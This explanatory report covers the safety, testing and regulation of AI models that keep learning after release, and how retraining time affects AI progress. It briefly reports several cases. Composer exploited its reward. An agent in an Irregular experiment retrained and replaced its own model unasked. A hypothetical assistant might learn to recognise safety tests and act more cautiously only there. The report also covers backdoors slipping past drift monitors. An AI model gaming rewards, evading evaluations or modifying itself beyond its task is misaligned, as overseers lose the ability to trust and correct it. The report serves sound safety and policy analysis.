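Updates could make a model less safe by training it in situations that nobody selected for safety. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward dishonesty and add examples of good conduct, but after release the agent learns from whatever work its users give it. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their jobs reward billable hours. An agent that sells products might become more manipulative if manipulation increases sales.

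Continued learning could also undo the effect of filtering pretraining data. A developer may have removed text on dangerous subjects, but an agent that keeps learning could pick up the same information from users. That information might arrive a little at a time, which is harder to catch than a single suspicious dataset.

Reflection can also change an agent's values. An agent may notice that two of its goals conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unhelpful, and decide which should come first. It may also meet a situation that its instructions don't cover. The essay draws on Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do something similar when they begin with ordinary moral intuitions and adopt utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. The result may be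 admirable, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as the conclusion that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering.

Today's chatbots can reason like this, but they lose their conclusions when the conversation ends unless the software stores them. An agent with lasting memory could keep its conclusions and build on them. According to the essay, other researchers disagree about whether an agent's reflection would extend to its highest goals. An agent could think carefully about how to do a task without questioning whether to do it.

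The last route is spread between copies of an agent. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusion can influence all of them. The essay argues that values that include a desire for long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with them has a reason to pass them on. Something similar already happens indirectly, as some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that helps other people bring out the same persona.

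Of these routes, uncurated training has the most support, from the experiments on refusals and bad advice and from Composer's exploitation of its reward. But these experiments measured behaviour, and a model that has stopped refusing has not necessarily acquired a new goal. Spread through shared memory has partial support. Shao and colleagues showed that stored experience can change one agent's behaviour, and the same plausibly applies to several agents reading the same notes, but they did not test whether agents deliberately pass values on. Change through reflection is supported by argument and by analogy with human philosophers, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

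### Private data in shared weights

If a chatbot's weights are frozen, what one customer types can't reach another customer through the model. The text stays in that customer's context and in any logs or memories the company keeps. If the company trains a shared model on these conversations, a later user may be able to extract parts of them.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which a model, after an update, reproduced sensitive information without access to the original source. This affected every service that used the same weights. The experiment doesn't show how often a commercial product with many customers would leak such information. The risk probably depends on how many times the information appears in the training data and whether the developer removes private details before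 training.

Once a model's weights contain a document's contents, restricting access to the original or deleting it won't prevent the model from revealing them. If several customers' private data entered the weights at different times, each deletion could require returning to a different checkpoint and repeating the later updates.

A company can avoid most of this by giving each customer a separate adapter and leaving the shared weights frozen. Adapters are small enough that one copy of the main model can serve many customers at once. Deleting a customer's data then means deleting one adapter and, if necessary, training a new one. But customers no longer benefit from training on other customers' data, which is much of the reason for learning from users.

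A company also needs to control who or what can start an update. According to Irregular, an agent working on a routine task retrained and replaced its own model without being asked.

### Repairs and how well they worked

Short training runs can also restore safety. Researchers have tried several repairs, with very different results.

| Damage | Repair | Before repair | After repair | Fully restored |
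|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless examples (Guo and colleagues) | 10 safety examples afterwards | 60 to 86 percent unsafe | 0 percent | Yes |
| Alpaca training of GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | 1,000 safety examples mixed in | 31.8 percent harmful | 22.1 percent | No |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | 200 harmless examples afterwards | Broad misalignment | None measured | Yes |
| Self-training (Shao and colleagues) | Safety training afterwards | 59.5 percent safe | 62.75 percent | No |
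| Notes from past work (Shao and colleagues) | Instruction to treat notes only as references | 54.4 percent refused | 66.9 percent | No |

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo row, "before repair" means the same training without safety examples. Adding more safety examples did not steadily improve the result, since 500 gave a rate of 19.7 percent. Safety training seems to have worked better as a separate last step than mixed in with the other training, but the studies used different models and measures, so this pattern is only plausible, and the self-training result is an exception to it.

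The most successful repairs are quick enough to repeat after every update. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals, even in models that had been trained on 5,000 harmless examples. Training on those 50 would take a small part of a ten-hour cycle. However, they checked the repaired models' usefulness mainly with exam-style questions, which don't test whether a model has also begun to refuse harmless requests. The models were also small by current standards.

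A repair works this well when the developer knows what is missing and can write examples of it. Refusals are easy to demonstrate, but it is harder to write 50 examples that correct a slight tendency to flatter, and OpenAI's release checks for its GPT-4o update did not include a test for flattery.

The forum essay on continual learning suggests regular character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values and habits instead of individual refusals. A developer could do a little of this training each day before releasing the updated model to users. This might help in situations that no list of refusals covers, but the essay gives no measurements. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) adds that what such training should teach will change as laws and social norms change. The developer then has to teach new preferences while preserving older ones that still apply.

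Developers can also limit how far an update moves the model. One method works like Learning without Forgetting, but compares the new model's outputs with those of the original, safety-trained model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found that this partly reduced the changes caused by training on example answers. If each update is kept close only to the previous checkpoint, small changes can add up to a large one over many updates. Comparing every update with the same tested checkpoint avoids this, but eventually leaves the model little room to learn.

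*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead removes the training examples that contribute most to the drift. Measuring safety directly throughout training takes a lot of computation, so the method selects examples by the size of their gradients. In a test on Qwen2.5, training on examples with moderate gradients left the model's safety about as robust to small changes in its weights as before.

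People and monitoring software can read text memory. A monitor could look for a note such as "refunds lead to high ratings" and delete it before the agent used it again. Readability alone doesn't prevent the damage, as the coding agent's lost refusals show. Text memory also has a drawback, because an agent can copy text files more easily than weights.

Removing bad data from weights takes more work, and fast retraining would help most here. Suppose a developer discovers that a 70-billion-weight model was trained on poisoned text a month ago, along with 10 billion tokens of other new text. The developer can go back to the checkpoint from before then and train again on the cleaned data. With 5 percent replay, this takes about ten hours on 220 H100s by the earlier estimate, plus post-training and tests. If the poisoned text was in the original pretraining data, the same approach requires retraining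 from scratch. Until that finishes, the developer has to withdraw the model, keep using it with extra safeguards, or try to train the backdoor away without knowing whether that worked.

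## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

OpenAI's release checks missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had at least run them on the model it was about to release. A developer who updates a model every few hours may have people using a checkpoint that nobody has tested. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. A safety test measures how one checkpoint behaves, with particular instructions and tools, in response to particular requests.
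2. An update changes the weights.
3. A change in the weights can change the behaviour that the test measured.
4. A result for the old checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the new one.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition, and the experiments on refusals and bad advice support step 3. The conclusion leaves open how quickly test results become inaccurate. That varies from update to update, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that an evaluation of a continually learning model "has a half-life", which suggests steady decay. Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals in 25 training steps, while Öncel and colleagues trained six models on billions of tokens and barely changed their average scores. Results for a frozen model can stay accurate for a year, unless people find new attacks or connect the model to new tools. Whether a result is still valid depends on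 how much the model's behaviour has changed since the test, and the time elapsed is a poor guide to that.

There is an exact way to state this. Suppose the old and new checkpoints answer the same requests. The total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to any set of answers. Harmful answers are one such set, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ

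If tests showed that the old checkpoint fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and the developer would accept twice that rate, the old tests are enough only if δ is at most 0.0001. An update that changes one answer in a hundred can have a δ of 0.01, and the formula then guarantees only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer has to run new tests to find out.

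The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways in which a coding assistant that learns from its users could drift from its test results. It could learn about attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could become less willing to refuse, because many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and the model learns to give way to objections. It could also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. This last case would be the hardest to deal with, since repeating the test on every checkpoint would not reveal it. All three cases are imagined, and the Initiative thinks that frontier models which learn continually at scale are still "pretty far" off by the standards of AI.

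In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) raises the more practical objection that current methods of safety testing are too expensive to repeat continually. She also says that post-training with reinforcement learning is too expensive to do repeatedly, but this claim is too strong, because Cursor already repeats a smaller version of it about every five hours. She thinks that whether testing can keep up depends on how many models there are, how often they change and how large each change is.

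### When testing takes longer than training

If a developer needs 90 days to train a model and 21 days to test it, a new version takes 111 days. Cutting training to five hours would make it 432 times as fast, but a new version would still take a little over 21 days, so the developer could release new versions only about five times as often.

The developer could test many checkpoints at once. If training produced a checkpoint every five hours and each went through 21 days of tests, a tested model would be ready every five hours. Each would be three weeks old when people first used it, and about 100 checkpoints would be in testing at any time. The developer can rent more computers for this, but it can't easily hire 100 times as many expert testers.

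Faster training would have one clear benefit for safety. If a model fails its tests and the developer has to train and test it again, this takes 222 days with slow training and about 42 with fast training. A developer that can retrain a flawed model in hours has less reason to release it.

But fast training also increases the temptation to shorten the tests. Cutting a week of testing shortens the cycle by 6 percent when training is slow and by a third when it is fast.

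Published testing times vary widely. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days, and that some tests used earlier checkpoints instead of the final model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release that month. These figures are old for this field, and they measure different things, since OpenAI's six months included fixing problems as well as finding them. They also don't show how long a thorough test needs to take.

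### Showing that failures are rare

If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which gives

n ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one.

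If a model is updated every five hours, testing each update with 30,000 trials means running 1.7 trials a second. This takes little compute if software can score the answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a 70-billion-weight model needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write them all, roughly a thousandth of what an update on 10 billion new tokens takes. The answers take more processor time than this ratio suggests, because processors are less efficient at writing text than at training. If a person has to spend a minute judging each answer, each update requires 500 hours of work, so 100 people would have to be working at all times. If each trial is an hour-long task for an agent, 6,000 trials have to run at once.

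Those 30,000 trials cover one kind of failure. A developer who wants the same assurance about ten separate kinds of dangerous request needs 300,000 trials. The result also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, which may differ from what users ask.

Testing many checkpoints gives bad ones more chances to pass. A checkpoint with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 requests has a 5 percent chance of passing. A developer that produced such a checkpoint every five hours and released any that passed would release one about every four days. The rule also rejects good models. One with a failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has a 63 percent chance of failing at least one trial. More trials would reduce both kinds of error. The developer could also count some of the evidence from earlier checkpoints, but that is sound only if the updates since then changed the model little.

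### Small losses that add up

A release rule that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss small losses that recur, like the gradual loss of refusals described earlier. Suppose the rule allows each update to lower the safety score by at most 1 percent of its current value, and every update lowers it by exactly that much. After 50 updates, or a little over ten days at one every five hours, every checkpoint has passed, but the score has fallen to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, of its original value.

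Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference prevents this. If no checkpoint may score more than 3 percent below the original tested model, the fourth update fails.

A fixed reference also makes the loss easier to detect. Suppose the original model refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests in a test. Detecting the first 1 percent loss takes about 9,200 test requests for each checkpoint, by the sample-size rule for live comparisons. After ten such losses, the model refuses about 86 percent, and around 170 requests are enough to distinguish it from the original. A developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would need the larger number every time.

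Real updates would not all lower the score by the same amount. If gains and losses of 1 percent were equally likely, the score after 50 updates would typically be about 7 percent above or below where it started. A steady decline is more likely when something pushes the updates in one direction, such as users rewarding the model for complying.

The developer will eventually want to change the reference, because the original model is outdated or because the developer has deliberately changed how the model should behave. Each new reference needs the full set of tests. If the developer checks it only quickly, small losses can again add up from one reference to the next.

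### Release gates and limits on drift

The most dependable remedy is to keep the model that learns separate from the model that people use. The developer updates a copy in the background, saves a checkpoint, tests it and releases it only if it passes. Cursor runs tests of this kind before each Composer release. Users always get tested weights, but they have to wait for the tests to finish, and any fault that the tests don't cover will still reach them.

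Gates are hardest to run when there are many separate models. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 checkpoints a day, and testing each one with 30,000 trials would take more than 21 billion trials. In another scenario, half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Nobody could test each of these checkpoints the way a flagship model is tested now.

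The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger new tests. By the inequality for δ, a limit strict enough to rule out new rare failures would block almost any useful update. A looser limit can't rule them out, but it is still useful as an alarm. The alarm can miss dangerous changes, though, because the developer has to choose the requests on which to measure drift. A model with a backdoor, for example, could answer everyday requests exactly as before while answering a few dangerous ones differently.

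The Initiative also suggests building models with stable parts that hold the safety behaviour and other parts that learn. The experiments in which adapters weakened safety suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because new weights can override the ones that produced a refusal, even if those are kept.

The Initiative also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help. If researchers knew that about 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every update instead of testing the model on a huge number of requests. It might catch a decline before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that nobody has mature tools for following the same features through training. Such a tool would also have to check more than whether a model detects harmful requests,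 since the models that Guo and colleagues damaged still seemed to recognise them.

The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns after release. These would make a faulty update easier to trace, though they would not prevent one.

### Tests cheap enough to repeat

Some safeguards work while the model is in use, so they don't depend on a test before release. An online classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. In a later version of the talk, Chan adds that probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, perform about as well as full language models at a fraction of the cost. A classifier that reads only text works the same way after the model is updated, although the model may give new kinds of answers. A probe is trained on the internal activity of one checkpoint, and an update can shift that activity,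 so the developer has to check the probe again too.

Chan's other candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks that a model's answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. The test still works after the laws change, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct behaviour in advance. But for the same reason, a chatbot that answers every dangerous request in both English and German would pass, so metamorphic tests have to be used alongside tests that check for the right answer. Chan says that neither method has yet been tried on continually learning models, and that the two together are probably not enough.

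Repeating the same tests can also make them less informative. If the results feed back into training, even indirectly, the model may adapt to the tests without becoming safer. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, holding some tests back, and replacing tests regularly, though writing new ones takes people's time.

A developer can also match the amount of testing to the size of the change. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose models, treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, companies that sign the code run lighter evaluations at trigger points. They also reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

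This approach needs a good way to decide which updates count as small. The amount of data or computing is a poor measure, because the experiments on refusals weakened them with very little of either. Testing the model's behaviour is a better one, so every update needs a quick check of refusals and other known weak points before the developer can treat it as small.

Suppose a developer runs quick tests on every checkpoint and starts a full three-week test of the newest one every three weeks. If a fault enters just after a full test has begun and the quick tests miss it, the next full test could start up to three weeks later and would take another three weeks to produce results. People could be using the faulty model for six weeks. The developer could shorten this period by starting full tests more often or by reporting serious findings before a test ends.

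### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have to decide which changes turn an approved product into a new one. The EU AI Act sets separate rules on this for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support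 or input to the paper's series.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

Nobody can describe in advance the weights a system will learn from future data, but a provider can describe the update method, the kind of data and the limits within which performance must stay. In CERRE's interpretation, performance changes from online learning may fall under the exception, but only within the limits set in the original risk assessment. A system that updates every hour could therefore go through 8,760 updates a year without a new assessment. If an update took the system outside those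 limits, the exception would no longer cover it, and the provider might need a new assessment. In practice, the provider would have to check each hourly update automatically against fixed limits, so the exception works much like a drift limit with a fixed reference.

Ordinary retraining is a less clear case. CERRE describes a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE considers this example ambiguous, along with one in which a software supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. A provider can avoid some of the uncertainty by planning for a wide range of changes in the first assessment, which makes that assessment more work but later updates easier.

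In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and others use its scores to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm levels on the ward. The first system's supplier retrains it on data from newer patients, within its approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Each system can comply with the rules on updates while the combination becomes less safe. With hourly updates, the other suppliers would have little chance to notice and adjust.

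A new assessment may be less burdensome than it sounds. For most of the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. CERRE also points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This rule is easy to apply when someone replaces one component of a machine. It is harder to apply when an update adjusts all of a network's weights, because the update could affect any aspect of the network's behaviour and the company has to run tests to find out which aspects changed.

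None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not change the exception for learning systems. Systems already on the market when the duties start come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that keeps learning by the same method might never count as having a new design, and so might stay outside the rules. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

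### Updates to general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the legal position depends on whether the developer updates the model or retrains it from scratch. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from its large pretraining run and treat any later development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model. Hourly incremental updates therefore never create a new model. The company has to keep its documentation current and, if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, assess the risks continuously. The guidelines allow it to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

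Full retraining begins with another large pretraining run, so under the same interpretation each retrained model is a new model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. A company that fully retrained such a model every ten hours would have produced 33 more models before the first notification was due. It would presumably ask to notify the Commission of the whole series at once. A ten-hour interval therefore leads to very different duties under the first two readings of the retraining claim.

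Updates also count towards the total. The guidelines tell companies below the threshold to track the computing they use throughout the model's life. Even if no single update looked important, a model that started with Apertus's 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then received an update of 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP every ten hours would cross 10²⁵ after about 740 updates, or ten months.

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Even then, it has to document only the modification. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, adds that a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and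 a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

A third of Apertus's training compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 510 of the ten-hour updates. A company would become a provider after about seven months of updates if they count together, but could go on updating for years without becoming one if each counts as a separate modification.

The threshold exempts most small businesses that adapt a model, as intended, but it is a poor measure of danger. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 for five passes on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is about one 20-millionth of the threshold for that model, but it can remove most of its refusals.

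The guidelines and the FAQ set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind the courts. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### American rules on modified models

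The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software, and since 2022 federal law has expressly allowed it to approve planned changes to a product along with the product itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan generally needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

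A device updated hourly could work under such a plan if the manufacturer could run the approved tests every hour. But the tests would need fresh medical data with reliable diagnoses, and confirming a diagnosis can take weeks. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. Retraining a scan reader on images from a new type of scanner fits that description much better than learning from whatever patients arrive.

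California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law for frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer count towards the total. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, as the law sets no numerical test.

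A model updated every hour could therefore need 8,760 reports a year or none, depending largely on the developer's own criteria. Because the criteria are public, outsiders can at least see whether a developer compares each update with the previous checkpoint or with the last version it reported on. If the developer uses the previous checkpoint, the model could change a great deal over many updates without any one of them counting as substantial.

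New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely, so developers will probably face the same question under the New York law.

| Rules | Hourly update with no new approval or report | What triggers more |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The first assessment covered the change | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |
| EU, general-purpose model, same company | Any incremental update | A new pretraining run, or passing 10²⁵ FLOP in total |
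| EU, general-purpose model, another company | Almost any update | Using over a third of the original computing |
| FDA | The approved plan covers the change | A significant change outside the plan |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The update is not a substantial modification | A substantial modification |

### Who is responsible for what a model learns

All these rules work best when one company controls the updates. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, considers what happens if users' activity changes the weights instead. There could then be at least as many models as users. The computing used before release would be a less reliable guide to what a model can do, and an audit at release would miss anything the model learned later. Some lawyers prefer to regulate AI companies' conduct instead of individual models, but he thinks that approach would also become less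 effective, since important changes would happen after the company had finished its work on the model.

That last point applies less to the updates described in earlier sections. When Cursor or ByteDance updates a shared model, the company chooses the data, the reward and the tests. A regulator could therefore inspect the updating process, including how the company tests and releases checkpoints, instead of examining every checkpoint.

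Wilf-Townsend uses the example of an insurance agent to show why blame is hard to assign. A developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. By using it, the agent gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect or prevent it, while the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns.

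In an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes holding whoever deploys a model responsible for the harm it causes. The article compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning. Beyond that, a business that lets a model learn from its work would be liable for any harm, even if the business had been careful.

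Strict liability would make businesses cautious about what they let a model learn. But the proposal depends mostly on the condition it places on developers, and the experiments on refusals suggest that current safeguards would not meet it. The comparison with electricity also assumes that customers can inspect what is on their side of the meter. A householder can hire an electrician to check the wiring, but few businesses could find out what a model has learned. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual models, and warns that such monitoring would threaten privacy, because most of what a personal model learns is about its user.

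## Models of how retraining time affects the pace of AI progress

AI systems already help to develop their successors. If they came to do all of the research, each better system could speed up work on the next. This feedback might lead to a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. But a better training method produces a more capable system only after a developer trains one with it. If each training run takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the research is.

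Suppose a new generation of AI models takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI made the research 100 times as fast, the cycle would shrink from 12 months to 3.1, so generations would arrive about four times as often. If training took only ten hours, the same speed-up would shrink the cycle from nine months to about three days. A developer with research that fast would try hard to shorten training too, so the pace of progress would depend heavily on how much training can be shortened.

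### Five doublings or six

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how much retraining would slow AI progress. Forethought describes the work as a rough note. The note measures progress in software doublings, each of which halves the computing a developer needs to reach the same capability.

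Forethought first estimates how progress would accelerate if retraining took no time. Once AI does all AI research, the pace would double after about five software doublings, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. Forethought then adds retraining time by treating each generation as a research stage followed by a retraining stage. For generations to arrive twice as fast, both stages have to take half as long. Five doublings halve the research time, and the developer uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable system with half the computing, which halves the training time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five.

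To turn this into time, suppose the first software doubling takes one month and the pace doubles after every n doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before, and all of them together take

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/n)) months

This gives 7.7 months for n = 5 and 9.2 months for n = 6, an increase of 19 percent, which matches Forethought's figure of roughly 20 percent. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every software doubling, retraining raises n from 1 to 2 and the total from 2 months to 3.4. Retraining therefore matters most when progress would otherwise have been extremely fast. The totals are finite because each doubling takes less time than the last, so capability in the equations becomes infinite at the end of that time. Real systems would reach some other limit first.

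### Why the spreadsheet gives a larger slowdown

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that starts when AI takes over all the research. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and the AI system took 100 days to train. One version of the model leaves out retraining, so every improvement takes effect at once. The other splits computing equally between research and further training. The table shows the results for the case where the pace doubles after three software doublings.

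| Length of the starting run | Months to infinite capability without retraining | With retraining | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 5 | 16 | 3.2 times |
| 30 days | 5 | 10 | 2 times |

With other settings, the slowdown was 3 to 3.5 times for the 100-day run and 2 to 2.5 times for the 30-day run.

In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In the simple theory, it arrives gradually and developers shorten their runs along the way, so the runs are short by the time progress is ten times as fast. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if runs still take three months when it begins, but much more plausible if they take a month or less.

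Automation looks gradual so far. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Gradual automation favours the simple theory, but the theory also holds only if developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up, and there is no public evidence that frontier developers are doing this.

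The spreadsheet models something closer to a very long incremental update than to full retraining, because new training adds to what the system has already learned. Starting again from random weights would discard that training and could cause a larger slowdown. Ege Erdil made a version that does start again, but Forethought's note doesn't include results from it. Part of the threefold slowdown comes from taking half the computing away from research. The note is also inconsistent about how much the effective amount of training grows in 200 days, which is 13-fold in its table but 100-fold in its text. The multipliers are therefore only a rough guide.

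A later analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), includes a version in which some software progress goes into faster training. This did not change its main conclusion. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take either enormous efficiency gains or a major new approach to AI.

### Using efficiency gains to shorten training

Forethought's sixth doubling requires developers to turn better software into shorter training runs. They have done this for small models. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every nine months. AI can find some of these savings itself. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article on a personal website, describes an automated search that made about 700 attempts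 and cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. Six successive cuts of that size would halve the training time.

It may be harder to do the same for frontier systems. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new methods work best in huge runs, a developer who shrinks the run loses some of their benefit. In an extreme version,

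capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing. Halving the computing then cuts capability to a quarter, and no software doubling can make up the loss. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this extreme case is true. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept making the runs larger. If short runs became more valuable, researchers might look for methods that suit them.

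Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't divide the training among enough processors. The rules for training steps give a rough estimate of how much more. Suppose a run is already as parallel as it can be, so its length depends only on the number of steps. Under Step-Law, halving the steps means training on about a fifth of the data. If each software doubling halves the data a system needs, halving the run's length takes 2.3 software doublings instead of one. The pace would then double after 7.3 software doublings, and by the formula above, the whole process would take 43 percent longer than without retraining, which is still a moderate slowdown. The slowdown would be far worse if better software stopped reducing the number of steps, because runs could then get no shorter.

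Forethought also leaves out improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run a system. It says these and other post-training improvements might allow very fast progress on their own. Leaving them out is probably the weakest part of the analysis, since Cursor already updates all of Composer's weights about every five hours. But developers usually can't add a new architecture to existing weights, so retraining time slows research on architectures and pretraining much more than research on post-training.

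### Daily updates in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that mostly avoids full retraining. In January 2027, OpenBrain trains its system Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning, updating the weights every day on data that the previous day's version generated. By June, a successor, Agent-3, has made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, and a shortage of computing power limits further progress. OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs and keeps using near-continuous reinforcement learning. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. It has the same pretraining setup as Agent-3 but more and better post-training.

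Cursor's updates show that a company can release new weights this often, but they don't show that such updates can turn a good research assistant into a system better than any human researcher.

The supporting analysis *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that developers can use better algorithms almost immediately to train better systems. Its simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, between an AI that can replace the best programmers and one that can replace the best AI researchers, which is enough time for one 100-day training run. The scenario's last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to a system far better than people at every mental task, takes about a month. The timetable therefore requires either much shorter training runs or updates that achieve as much as retraining.

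Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. According to the scenario's website, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published it, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Models of the feedback from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing. They multiply three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

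- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well
- how much capability grows when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the unknown elasticity times 6.5 is above 1, so the elasticity has to be above about 0.15. This means one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

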